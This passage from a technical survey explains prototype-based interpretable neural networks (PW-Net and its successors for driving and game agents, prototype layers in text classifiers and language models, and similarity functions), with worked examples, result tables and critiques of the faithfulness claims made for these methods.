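Suppose the encoder places the current state at (1, 2), and steering has a weight of −1 for the left turn and +1 for the right turn. The left-turn transformation doubles the first coordinate and drops the second. The right-turn transformation drops the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 0.1.

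| Prototype | Activations of the example state | Squared distance before the transformation | Squared distance after it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | (2, 2) | 1 | 4 | 0.22 |
| Right turn | (1, 5) | 9 | 0.09 | 2.49 |

The steering score is 2.49 − 0.22 = 2.27. A function such as the hyperbolic tangent, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, turns this into 0.98, a hard right turn. Without the transformations, the scores would have been 0.69 for left and 0.11 for right, and the car would have steered moderately left.

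### Training by imitation

PW-Net learns from recordings of the original agent. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (2023), which applies the method to energy storage, describes the training procedure. The original agent first runs to produce pairs of states and actions. For each recorded state, the wrapper computes its own action, and gradient descent reduces the difference between that action and the recorded one.

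| Part | Where it comes from | Does training change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | The original agent | No |
| Example states | People | No |
| Transformations | Learned | Yes |
| Prototype vectors | The encoder and transformations, applied to the example states | Only through the transformations |
| Readout weights | People | No |

PW-Net therefore doesn't need ProtoPNet's projection step. Each prototype is the exact encoding of a real state, even while training moves it. Once training ends, the wrapper can store the prototype vectors instead of encoding the example states again at every move.

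If the transformation is linear, with a matrix A, any constant it adds cancels when PW-Net subtracts one set of transformed activations from the other. The squared distance is then ‖A(z − s)‖², where s is the example state's activations. This is the learned distance of generalized matrix LVQ, except that each prototype has its own matrix and stays tied to a real state. Because the example states are fixed, PW-Net learns which differences from them matter for imitating the agent.

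### Prototypes that the network learns

People have to choose PW-Net's examples, which takes time and knowledge of the task. Borzillo and colleagues tried to remove this step with Shared-PW-Net, which learns a common pool of prototypes and assigns them to actions during training.

Each action has a fixed number of slots, and each slot starts as a mixture of all the prototypes in the pool. Training gradually sharpens the mixture until one prototype remains. Without the random noise the method adds, if a slot's scores for two prototypes are 1 and 0, their shares are initially 0.73 and 0.27. Dividing the scores by 0.1 before the softmax raises the first share to more than 0.9999. An extra loss penalizes assigning the same prototype to two slots of the same action.

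Shared-PW-Net uses one transformation for all prototypes and learns its readout weights. Each prototype starts at the centre of a cluster of states in which the original agent performed a given action. Projection moves each prototype to the nearest recorded state every two passes through the data, starting from the tenth.

Borzillo and colleagues compared Shared-PW-Net with PW-Net and two simpler variants that also learn their prototypes and weights. The first projects its prototypes only at the end of training, and the second projects them as often as Shared-PW-Net does. The figures are averages over 15 runs of 30 episodes each.

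| Agent | Car Racing reward | Squared difference from the original's actions | Pong reward | Same action as the original in Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 218.41 | | 11.94 | |
| PW-Net | 218.57 | 0.06 | 10.72 | 88.9% |
| Shared-PW-Net | 219.35 | 0.44 | 13.03 | 88.1% |
| Variant with one projection | 112.05 | 343.80 | 8.85 | 84.8% |
| Variant with repeated projection | 111.97 | 2.88 | 9.97 | 81.7% |

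Kenny and colleagues report that PW-Net performs no worse than the original agents. That fits the Car Racing result, but in Pong PW-Net scored about 1.2 points lower, a larger gap than the variation between runs would explain. Shared-PW-Net did at least as well as the original agent in both games without any human-chosen examples.

Both simpler variants lost about half the reward in Car Racing, which shows that learning prototypes is not easy here. Borzillo and colleagues credit Shared-PW-Net's success to its slots and the initial values of its prototypes. With four prototypes and two slots per action, starting from clusters instead of random vectors raised the Car Racing reward from 211.48 to 219.20 and made the results much more consistent across runs. With six prototypes, starting from clusters made almost no difference, and in Pong it sometimes lowered the reward.

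Learning the weights brings back a problem that PW-Net avoids, which is that a prototype can count against the action whose slot it fills. In one Shared-PW-Net for Car Racing, a left-turn prototype fills a slot for steering and another for accelerating, while two right-turn prototypes fill slots for steering and braking. Borzillo and colleagues take this to mean that the car accelerates on fairly straight roads and brakes before curves, which is more sensible than concluding that it speeds up in left turns and slows down in right ones. But readers can't settle this from the slots alone, because a prototype with a negative weight for accelerating would be a reason not to accelerate. They need the weights as well as the pictures, as they did with García-Cuesta and colleagues' prototype of a zero that counted against the class zero.

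### Prototypes selected from recordings

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) separates the search for prototypes from the imitation. Its method first picks one recorded state for each action, then trains an ordinary PW-Net with those states as fixed examples.

To pick them, a small one-layer network maps each recorded state's activations, typically about 100 numbers, to a vector of 50. Each action also has a learned vector, called a proxy. One loss gathers the states around the proxy of the action the agent took:

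log(1 + Σ exp(α(d − ε))) for states with the proxy's own action

log(1 + Σ exp(−α(d − ε))) for all other states

Here d is the distance from a state to the proxy, ε is a margin, and α controls how heavily the worst-placed states count. With α = 10 and ε = 0.5, a state with the proxy's own action adds 0.05 to the first sum at a distance of 0.2, but 148 at a distance of 1. (Vamshi and Yang print the two signs in front of α the other way round. That would scatter the states of an action, the opposite of what they describe, so it is probably a misprint.)

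A second loss preserves the shape of the data. Vamshi and Yang assume that the recorded states lie on a curved surface, or manifold, inside the latent space, and that small pieces of it are nearly flat. For some of the states, the method fits a flat three-dimensional piece to each one's nearest neighbours, adding more neighbours as long as the piece still describes them well. Two states count as similar if they are close along such a piece, but similarity falls much faster with distance off it. In one of their settings, similarity is 0.71 after moving a distance of 1 along the piece and 0.06 after moving the same distance away from it. The loss pushes the two states' new vectors towards a distance of 2(1 − similarity) from each other.

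After training, the recorded state nearest to each proxy becomes the prototype. The search took about seven hours, or two with parallel computation.

The method requires classes, so for continuous actions Vamshi and Yang label each state with its strongest action. They separate left from right for Car Racing but generally ignore the sign, so a motor that turns hard in either direction gives the same class. The single example for that class can then show only one of the two opposite movements.

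The six test environments were the two games, a walking robot, a lunar lander, a simulated humanoid that has to stand up, and Acrobot, a jointed pendulum that has to swing upwards.

| Environment | Original agent | PW-Net | Automatic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.56 | 220.72 | 220.91 |
| Pong | 12.07 | 10.72 | 14.96 |
| Bipedal Walker | 312.32 | 308.27 | 312.10 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.75 | 216.38 | 218.01 |
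| Humanoid Standup | 74,931 | 74,980 | 75,113 |
| Acrobot | −85.54 | −84.67 | −83.12 |

Automatic selection matches or beats PW-Net in every environment, but the comparison with human-chosen examples is weaker than it appears in the table. Vamshi and Yang write that the methods differ only in how they select prototypes, but took PW-Net's results for Car Racing and Pong from the original paper because they could not reproduce its human-chosen prototypes. Pong, where automatic selection has its clearest advantage, is therefore not a controlled comparison. In the other four environments, the PW-Net results use prototypes produced by simple rules, such as averaging an action's states, instead of human-chosen examples.

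Those simple rules did almost as well as the seven-hour search, which suggests that the choice of examples matters little for reward once the transformations can adapt to them. A baseline that used cluster centres as prototypes seems to contradict this, since it scored −423 in Lunar Lander and lost nearly every point in Pong. But the cause may be some other part of that baseline, because an average is just the centre of a single cluster, and Shared-PW-Net started successfully from cluster centres.

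### Can people predict what the agent will do?

In a user study by Kenny and colleagues, PW-Net led to better task performance and better-calibrated trust than either standard explanations or no explanation. Trust is well calibrated when people rely on an agent in situations it can handle and doubt it in those it can't. The result is more encouraging than that of HIVE, where participants tended to trust wrong image classifications that came with explanations. It is also much easier for a layperson to judge a left turn than a warbler's head.

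To test what such explanations add, Vamshi and Yang asked two groups of 25 people to rate, on a five-point scale, whether the car would drive safely in each of 20 Car Racing scenes. One group saw the automatically selected prototypes. The other read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available.

Ten scenes came from the ordinary game, and the car drove safely in all of them. The other ten came from a modified version with new types of road and red obstacles, and the car failed in all ten. Both groups rated the familiar scenes similarly. In the unfamiliar scenes, the group without prototypes overestimated the car's safety, while the group with prototypes rated it more accurately.

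Every unfamiliar scene ended in failure, so participants could do well by distrusting anything that looked unusual. The prototypes may have helped by showing what ordinary roads look like rather than how the car chooses its actions. A control group that saw random frames from the ordinary game could separate these explanations. Including unfamiliar scenes that the car handles safely would also help.

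Participants also rated how well each prototype represented its action. The human-chosen and automatic prototypes scored about the same for accelerating, and people slightly preferred the human-chosen ones for the other actions. Vamshi and Yang argue that automatic selection is most useful where choosing by hand is impractical, as with the humanoid's 17 controls. But the humanoid's states are long lists of physical measurements, and the study doesn't test whether people can understand such prototypes.

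Kenny and Shah have since applied the wrapper idea to a real self-driving car, using named concepts instead of example states. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (September 2026) describes their Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. CW-Net sits in the middle of the car's planning network and converts activations into concepts such as "close to cyclist", which the last part of the planner must use. Training required 130 million driving scenes with labelled concepts.

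On a private track, the test car always stopped when it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had detected the cyclist. CW-Net's concepts showed that the planner had not detected the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have caused a collision. A separate emergency brake had stopped the car. Knowing this gave the driver a reason to take over sooner.

Larger online studies gave similar results. The Rundown AI's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports a study of nine experts from Motional, the car's developer, and 30 other people, and a second study of 99 people. In the second, concepts helped people predict the car's behaviour more than speed and steering information did. These results support wrappers in general more than prototypes, because CW-Net learns what its concepts mean from labels rather than from a single example.

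### What the example states guarantee

PW-Net chooses its actions from similarities to human-chosen states. The hand-set weights show which action each of these states supports, but it is much less clear what "similar" means.

Like MEDIC's conditions, the calculation guarantees a match only for the example itself. For any other state, the score depends on the encoder and the transformation.

If the encoder gives two different roads the same activations, no transformation of those activations can tell the roads apart. The encoder was trained only to maximize reward, so the semantic gap found in the image networks can appear here too. A new state might match the left-turn example because of the bend in the road, the car's speed or its position on the track.

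Within those limits, the transformations can greatly change what counts as similar. In the worked example, the encoder placed the current state much closer to the left turn, but the wrapper matched it with the right turn. The separate transformations also put the scores on different scales. Dividing the outputs of the left-turn transformation by ten would divide its squared distances by 100. The left-turn score for the same state would rise from 0.22 to 3.26, and the car would steer left instead of right. Training prevents such a change if it makes the imitation worse, but it doesn't make the scales comparable to a person's sense of resemblance.

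High reward is therefore weak evidence that the examples mean what they appear to mean. García-Cuesta and colleagues got accurate digit classifiers from frozen random prototypes because the rest of the network adapted to them. One could test PW-Net for the same problem by swapping the left-turn and right-turn examples, keeping the weights, and retraining the transformations. The wrapper would then have to steer the wrong way in the two example states, but the transformations could stretch distances enough to confine the mistake to states very close to them. If the reward hardly fell, the pictures would be poor evidence of how the wrapper drives.

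### What imitation shows about the original agent

Kenny and colleagues call PW-Net "interpretable-by-design", while Vamshi and Yang describe its explanations as post-hoc. Both descriptions can be right, depending on whether the wrapper or the original agent is in control. If the wrapper replaces the original agent, its scores are part of the calculation that chooses the action. If the original agent stays in control and the wrapper runs alongside it, the scores explain the wrapper's imitation of that agent, and Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies.

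In Pong, PW-Net chose a different action from the original agent in about one of every nine decisions. Some of these differences are harmless, because several of the game's six actions have the same effect. But even when both choose the same action, they compute it differently. The original uses a weighted sum of the activations, without comparing them with examples such as a left turn.

Equal reward doesn't show that two agents behave alike. In Car Racing, the squared difference between Shared-PW-Net's actions and the original agent's was about seven times that of PW-Net, yet Shared-PW-Net earned slightly more reward. In Pong, the wrapper with automatic prototypes scored almost three points more than the agent it imitated. Vamshi and Yang suggest that prototypes can help a wrapper generalise better than the original. If so, the wrapper doesn't reliably show how the original behaves in situations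 where the wrapper plays better.

A successful imitation shows that the frozen activations contain enough information to choose good actions through a few comparisons. This is useful to know but not very surprising, since the original's last layer already chose its actions from the same activations. Successful imitation doesn't show that the original's behaviour was sensible. Training rewards the wrapper for agreeing with the original, so if the original brakes for no good reason, the wrapper learns to do the same, and a prototype picture of a sharp bend may then make the mistake look reasonable.

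Borzillo and colleagues suggest training prototype agents without imitation as future work. *This State Looks Like That* does this with ProtoSAC, an agent that has prototypes built in while it learns from rewards. Each prototype has its own range of likely actions, and the agent blends these according to each prototype's similarity to the current state. ProtoSAC earned as much reward as Soft Actor-Critic, the standard algorithm it builds on, so an agent may not have to give up reward to use prototypes from the start.

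## Prototype layers in sequence and language models

Sentences and fault logs vary in length, so designers of sequence networks must choose which vectors to compare with the prototypes. They have used one vector for the whole sequence, one for each sentence, or one for each phrase.

### Whole sequences and single sentences

Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, built ProSeNet on a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one element at a time and updates a vector called the hidden state at each step. ProSeNet scores the similarity between the last hidden state and each prototype as exp(−d), where d is the squared distance between them. The readout weights can't be negative. Every four passes through the data, training projects each prototype onto the nearest encoded training sequence.

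In one explanation, the restaurant review "pizza is good but service is extremely slow" has a similarity of 0.69 to the prototype "good food but worst service". That prototype has a weight of 2.1 for the negative class, so it adds 0.69 × 2.1 = 1.45 points. A prototype about slow service adds 0.30 × 1.1 = 0.33. Together, the two prototypes give the negative class 1.78 points.

On short Yelp reviews, ProSeNet was 95.5% accurate, compared with 95.6% for the same kind of recurrent network without prototypes. In a user study, people picked which of three prototypes was closest in sentiment to a review. The network's top match was the most popular choice in 62% of the questions that had a clear answer. Individual participants agreed with the most popular choice 67% of the time, so the network did almost as well as a typical person.

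Ming and colleagues used only reviews of fewer than 25 words. A longer review may praise the food, complain about the waiter and judge the price, and no single prototype is likely to match all of that. *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020) therefore introduces ProtoryNet, which matches each sentence separately. It keeps only the best-matching prototype for each sentence and feeds the sequence of matches to a recurrent network, which predicts the class.

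With a frozen sentence encoder, ProtoryNet was more accurate than ProSeNet on longer Yelp reviews (94.9% compared with 93.1%) but less accurate on short ones (86.3% compared with 94.3%). A version that also trained the encoder came within 1.9 points of DistilBERT, an ordinary language model, on average across six datasets. Hong and colleagues could also cut the number of prototypes from 200 to between 7 and 23 without losing accuracy.

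ProtoryNet has the shorter list, but its predictions are harder to check. With ProSeNet, a reader can add up the prototype matches to check the predicted class. ProtoryNet passes its matches through a recurrent network and then fully connected layers, so a reader can see which prototype each sentence matched but can't add up the matches this way.

### A pretrained language model as the encoder

*Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) adds a prototype layer to pretrained language models such as BERT and RoBERTa. These models split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a vector of activations for each token. Each vector also depends on the surrounding words, so "slow" has different activations in a review of a waiter than in a review of a film.

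Proto-lm represents a text as a weighted average of its token vectors. A small network gives each token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. For example, if two tokens have vectors (1, 1) and (3, 5) and weights 0.75 and 0.25, the text's vector is (1.5, 2).

The prototype layer outputs 1 divided by the ordinary, unsquared distance. The distances from (1.5, 2) to the prototypes (1, 1) and (4, 2) are 1.12 and 2.5, so the similarity scores are 0.89 and 0.40. Each prototype belongs to one class, and the readout weights start at 1 for that class and −0.5 for the others, as in ProtoPNet. The loss is a weighted sum of the cross-entropy and two other terms:

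cohesion = average ‖S − p‖² over the K farthest prototypes p of the text's own class

separation = −(average ‖S − p‖² over the K nearest prototypes p of other classes)

Here S is the text's vector. ProtoPNet pulls only the nearest prototype of the right class towards an image, while proto-lm pulls the K farthest ones towards a text. A large K therefore pulls many prototypes towards the same texts. Xie and colleagues found that the share of prototypes with a training text of their own was highest at K = 1 and fell sharply as K grew, while accuracy rose slightly.

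After training, proto-lm labels each prototype with the nearest training text of its class. The table compares accuracy with and without the prototype layer.

| Task | BERT-base without | BERT-base with | RoBERTa-large without | RoBERTa-large with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is a film review sentence positive? | 93.2% | 93.6% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| SST-5: the same, on five levels | 54.9% | 55.3% | 57.9% | 58.0% |
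| IMDb: is a whole film review positive? | 91.3% | 91.5% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 90.2% | 90.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| MNLI: does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 84.6% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| RTE: does one text imply another? | 66.4% | 68.1% | 86.6% | 88.6% |
| WNLI: what does a pronoun refer to? | 46.4% | 47.9% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

Most differences are well under a point. The gains on RTE are larger, reaching 6.1 points with BERT-large, but most of the baselines come from the language models' original publications, so the gains may reflect different training or tuning. The results do show that the layer needn't make a language model much worse at classification.

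Xie and colleagues also asked crowd workers to predict the model's answers. On SST-2, workers who saw the five closest prototypes were right 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for those who saw word-importance scores from LIME, a post-hoc method. This lead is small, given that the test used only 50 examples per task. Workers could also easily guess "positive" after reading five positive reviews, even if the reviews resembled the input in no other way.

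### Which words matched?

A ProtoPNet prototype has a position in a photograph, although the heatmap around it can mislead. A text vector has no comparable position because it mixes information from the whole sentence, and no standard method turns it back into words. If the matching training text is "The acting is superb but the plot drags", the reader can't tell whether the match comes from the acting, the plot or the word "but".

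Proto-lm highlights the tokens with the largest attention shares. It computes these shares before comparing the text with any prototype, so the highlighted tokens are the same whichever prototype the text matches. They show which tokens had the most weight in the text's vector, but not what the text has in common with a particular prototype.

Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023), in *This Reads Like That*, identify the words that contribute most to each match by deleting words from the input. Their method repeatedly removes the word whose loss lowers the similarity most, up to ten words. It then displays the smallest set of removed words that accounts for at least 75% of the total drop. If the similarity drops from 0.90 to 0.50, the displayed words must account for a drop of at least 0.30. The method does the same to the prototype's text, so the highlighted words in a prototype can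 change from one input to another.

On film reviews, removing the highlighted words lowered the probability of the predicted class by 52.9 percentage points, and keeping only those words lowered it by 2.6. For a network designed to select its own key words, the drops were 19.1 and 5.8 points. But the test favours a method that chooses words by deleting them, and the two networks also differ in other ways. Fanconi and colleagues call the highlighting post-hoc and note that it is slow because every deletion requires another run of the encoder.

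Other designs match phrases from the start. *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (2021) builds short patches from the words that receive the most attention. ProtoLens, introduced in *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* (Wei and Zhu, 2024), learns to pick a separate span of text for each prototype. It slides a window over the text, compares each window with the prototype, and uses the similarities to predict the span's centre and width. It then masks the text outside the span, encodes the text again, and uses only this second encoding for classification.

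For a positive film review, ProtoLens selected these spans:

| Span in the review | A text shown for the prototype | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "highly entertaining flick" | "this is a fun film & I highly recommend it" | 0.708 | 0.985 | 0.70 |
| "some great actors playing these characters" | "The acting by all of these actors is very good" | 0.730 | 0.931 | 0.68 |
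| "crime comedy that's often very funny" | "This film had some very funny moments" | 0.549 | 0.247 | 0.14 |

A short matching span is much clearer than a whole matching review, but it can still match for the wrong reason. In a negative review, ProtoLens matched "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" with a prototype about forcing oneself to sit through a film. The reviewer did dislike the film, but a reader couldn't tell that from those words alone.

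In Wei and Zhu's comparison, ProtoLens was 90.3% accurate on IMDb and ProtoryNet was 87.1% accurate. Hong and colleagues had reported the same 87.1% for ProtoryNet with a frozen encoder, but their fully trained version reached 91.4%. ProtoLens's advantage over earlier prototype networks is therefore smaller than it looks. On the other four datasets, ProtoLens matched or slightly beat the fully trained ProtoryNet.

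### Two gaps between explanation and calculation

Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) showed in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* that proto-lm's explanations can misrepresent what the model computed. The group included all three designers of proto-lm. They also examined two similar designs, ProtoTEx and ProtoPatient. ProtoTEx learns its prototypes and readout weights without assigning prototypes to classes. ProtoPatient, designed for diagnosis from clinical notes, has one prototype per class and no learned readout weights.

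ProtoTEx and proto-lm choose which prototypes to display by closeness alone and ignore the readout weights. But a weaker match can count for more if its weight is larger, as happened when PIPNet mistook a fish crow for a raven. Negative weights make the display more confusing, because the model may choose a class mainly by ruling out the others.

The other gap is between a prototype and the text displayed for it. Proto-lm displays the nearest training text but does not move the prototype vector to match it, so the model never compares the input with the text the reader sees. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between each prototype and its displayed text in proto-lm and ProtoTEx on two datasets, and found that it was above zero for every prototype.

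This also undermines a test in the original proto-lm work. Xie and colleagues removed the most similar prototypes, found that the model became less confident, and took this as evidence that the explanations were faithful. The test shows that the model uses its prototype vectors, but it did not involve the displayed texts.

The proposed remedy, Faithful Alignment, has two parts:

- Faithful Retrieval ranks prototypes by weight times similarity for the predicted class and rules out negative weights. In proto-lm, it sets every weight between a prototype and another class to zero.
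- Faithful Projection moves each prototype onto the nearest encoded training text after training. For proto-lm, the text must come from the prototype's own class.

ProtoPNet used projection for images and ProSeNet used it for text, replacing each prototype with the nearest encoding from the training data. Some later language-model designs still called their vectors prototypes but omitted this step.

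The table shows accuracy before and after the change. Llama-2-7b is much larger than BERT-base, and HoC is a set of cancer research abstracts in 11 classes.

| Design and encoder | SST-2 | SST-5 | QNLI | RTE | HoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-lm, BERT-base | 90.0 → 90.8 | 53.2 → 50.3 | 85.8 → 85.9 | 68.6 → 67.5 | 84.3 → 94.0 |
| Proto-lm, Llama-2-7b | 91.2 → 93.6 | 48.3 → 47.7 | 91.3 → 92.2 | 80.0 → 80.3 | 36.9 → 36.7 |
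| ProtoTEx, BERT-base | 90.8 → 91.1 | 50.5 → 48.7 | 90.3 → 82.0 | 66.7 → 53.0 | 95.3 → 89.3 |
| ProtoTEx, Llama-2-7b | 94.3 → 94.3 | 44.3 → 43.0 | 93.6 → 93.5 | 81.0 → 81.3 | 36.0 → 32.5 |
| ProtoPatient, BERT-base | 91.7 → 91.7 | 51.0 → 52.1 | 82.7 → 82.8 | 64.2 → 67.5 | 93.0 → 94.5 |

Averaged across all the encoders, accuracy rose by 0.7 points for proto-lm and 0.6 for ProtoPatient, and fell by 2.9 for ProtoTEx. Koulogeorge and colleagues describe the losses as minor. That is fair for proto-lm, but ProtoTEx with BERT-base lost 13.7 points on RTE, a task with two possible answers, and did barely better than guessing.

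They suspect that ProtoTEx suffers because its prototypes have no assigned class, so projection can move one onto a text from the wrong class. The ban on negative weights may also be to blame. By their description, ProtoTEx passes raw distances to the readout. If no weight is negative, moving closer to a prototype can never raise a class score, and the prototype that contributes most may be far away. In ProtoTEx, the ban would then enforce the reasoning by elimination that it was meant to prevent.

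The unmodified proto-lm also did much worse here than in 2023, scoring 62.1% on RTE with RoBERTa-large, down from 88.6%. Training settings evidently affect the scores far more than Faithful Alignment does, so small changes in the table mean little.

In further experiments that varied the amount of text available for projection, accuracy usually fell when many prototypes had to share a few training texts. Faithful Alignment, which ties the prototypes to actual training texts, also made models trained on SST-2 better at classifying IMDb reviews and tweets.

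Koulogeorge and colleagues argue for faithfulness from the structure of the calculation and give no numerical score for it. That argument is enough for these two gaps, because a projected prototype is the encoding of its text and its contribution is exactly its weight times its similarity. However, the encoder remains opaque, and the remedy doesn't show which words produced the match.

### Models that generate text

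Most of the evidence on prototype layers in language models comes from text classification. *ProtoSiTex* (2025), for example, assigns several labels to the same text. Generation is harder because the model must choose each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) uses prototypes inside a generative model rather than just before its readout. An ordinary transformer passes information between words through self-attention, in which every word can draw on all the earlier ones. Prototype Transformer replaces self-attention with 32 channels in each layer, each controlled by a prototype. Words that resemble a prototype add more information to its channel, and later words that resemble the prototype take more information from that channel. Some prototypes came to respond to concepts that people can name, such as "woman". Their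 meaning comes from the words that activate them rather than from a displayed training example.

The Prototype Transformer reached a perplexity of 29.5, compared with 25.8 for a standard transformer trained the same way. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A value of 16 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

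The largest test of prototypes at the output is PRISM, by Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*. A ProtoPNet-style readout would need a weight for every pair of a prototype and a token. With 16,384 prototypes and a vocabulary of about 50,000, that is some 800 million weights. PRISM avoids this by using prototypes to rebuild the model's final hidden state z, which the ordinary output layer W then turns into logits:

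logits = Wz = Wr + Σᵢ aᵢ(Wpᵢ)

The score aᵢ is the cosine similarity between z and prototype pᵢ, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. PRISM sets negative scores to zero and keeps only the highest few, 32 in the largest models. The residual r is the part of z that the chosen prototypes do not reconstruct. Each prototype supports a fixed set of tokens, which for one prototype includes "streams", "rivers" and "ponds".

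The training loss adds three terms to the cross-entropy. One shrinks the residual. The other two resemble R₁ and R₂ from the digit network, keeping each prototype near some token's hidden state and each hidden state near some prototype. Ley and colleagues leave out projection because a hidden state stands for many possible next tokens, while its training example contains only one. PRISM therefore shows training passages near a prototype but doesn't move the prototype onto any of them. This is the second gap that Koulogeorge and colleagues identified.

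The table compares PRISM with ordinary models of the same size after training on 10 billion tokens. The accuracy figures are averages over seven question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

| Parameters and training text | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, FineWeb-Edu | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.23% | 42.91% |
| 350 million, FineWeb-Edu | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.20% | 44.88% |
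| 760 million, FineWeb-Edu | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.35% | 45.22% |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.89% | 48.95% |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron-CC | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.67% | 47.32% |

PRISM had higher perplexity than the ordinary model in every comparison and matched its benchmark accuracy in only one. On Nemotron-CC, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to reach 49.75% accuracy, about what the ordinary model achieved with 10 billion. PRISM adds little computation, since training ran at 97% of the normal speed. Even the largest of these models is very small by 2026 standards.

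The residual makes PRISM's explanations weaker than they appear. Suppose z is (1, 2) and a token's output weights are (1, 1), so its logit is 3. If the chosen prototype is (1, 1), its cosine similarity to z is 0.95, and the prototype contributes 1.90 and the residual 1.10. If the prototype is (4, 2) instead, it contributes 4.80 and the residual −1.80, and the logit is still 3. ProtoPNet classifies from its similarity scores alone, but in PRISM the residual always supplies the rest of the logit, so the same prediction can have many different explanations.

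Training limits this freedom by keeping the residual small. In a 124-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, removing the residual raised the cross-entropy by 0.64, nearly doubling the perplexity, while removing the prototypes raised the cross-entropy by 8.1. The prototypes therefore carry most of the information, but the residual still matters.

Adding prototypes to an already trained model worked less well than it did for PW-Net's frozen agents. When Ley and colleagues trained prototypes on top of an ordinary story model, its predictions stayed about as good, but the average similarity between a prototype and its closest hidden state was at most 0.47, compared with 0.99 when they trained the whole model with prototypes from the start. At such low similarity, the passages displayed for a prototype would be a poor guide to what it represents.

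PRISM's prototypes can also be used to change what the model writes. Ley and colleagues used a keyword filter to find 86 prototypes that favour sexual vocabulary and suppressed them during generation. In 50,000 pairs of texts, another language model's average rating for explicit content fell from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, while its rating for text quality barely changed, from 1.010 to 1.003. The intervention subtracts five times each prototype's contribution, so it makes those words less likely than removing the prototypes would. This shows that the prototypes are useful for controlling output, but suppressing prototypes chosen for their vocabulary should reduce that vocabulary whether or not the displayed training passages explain the model's behaviour.

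## Design choices and what comparisons show

The networks described so far differ in several design choices at once, so their published scores rarely show which choice helped. Comparisons that change one choice and keep the encoder and training the same are more informative, but few exist. Even these can mislead, because training settings that suit one option may not suit another.

### Similarity functions

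*An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2025) tests four ways of scoring a patch's activations z against a prototype p in the same ProtoPNet-style network.

| Similarity | Formula | Highest score goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)) | Activations equal to p |
| Cosine | c = z·p / (‖z‖ ‖p‖) | Activations that point in the same direction as p |
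| Gaussian | exp(−½ (z − p)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − p)) | Activations equal to p, with more tolerance in some directions |
| HyperPG | exp(−(c − μ)² / 2σ²) | Activations whose cosine with p is μ |

The last two are probabilistic prototypes, which have a spread as well as a position. A Gaussian prototype has a matrix Σ that sets how far its examples may spread in each direction. HyperPG, which Li, Rudolf and colleagues introduced, adds only two numbers to the vector p: an expected cosine μ and a tolerance σ. Both formulas omit a factor that is constant for each prototype.

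Suppose the prototype is (1, 1). The Gaussian version has a standard deviation of 3 along the first coordinate and 0.5 along the second, and HyperPG has μ = 0.95 and σ = 0.05. The four functions then rank three inputs in four different orders:

| Activations | Euclidean | Cosine | Gaussian | HyperPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| (3, 1) | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
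| (3, 3) | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.0003 | 0.61 |

Euclidean similarity is highest for (1, 2), the nearest point. Cosine similarity ignores length, so (3, 3) is a perfect match. The Gaussian prototype scores (3, 1) highest, because it penalizes differences in the first coordinate much less than in the second.

Cosine and Euclidean similarity can rank vectors differently only when the vectors' lengths vary. If every vector has length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2c, where c is the cosine similarity, so both functions give the same ranking. The choice therefore depends on whether the length of the activations should count. Li, Rudolf and colleagues also argue that Euclidean distances lose meaning in high-dimensional spaces, where all points are far apart.

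Probabilistic prototypes are more flexible but harder to explain. With 128 coordinates, a full matrix Σ contains 8,256 separate numbers, and a reader who sees only a picture of the centre can't tell which differences the prototype tolerates. With HyperPG, an input identical to the vector p scores only 0.61 in the example, less than (1, 2), though someone who sees a picture of p would expect the opposite. Setting μ to 1 avoids this but removes the flexibility that distinguishes HyperPG from a cosine prototype with a width.

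The table gives accuracy for each function. The bird figures use a DenseNet-121 encoder, and the others use ResNet-50.

| Similarity | Birds (CUB) | Stanford Cars | Oxford Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 75.5% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| Euclidean | 33.6% | 36.2% | 15.0% |
| Gaussian | 45.9% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| Cosine | 68.7% | 79.6% | 85.5% |
| HyperPG | 70.7% | 79.0% | 87.8% |

The formulas alone cannot explain differences this large. Chen and colleagues reached 80.2% on birds with the same encoder and Euclidean prototypes. They trained on about 1,200 altered photographs per species, while Li, Rudolf and colleagues used about 30 in each pass through the data. In the networks of Soria and colleagues, Euclidean prototypes even beat Gaussian ones, by 83.9% to 81.4%.

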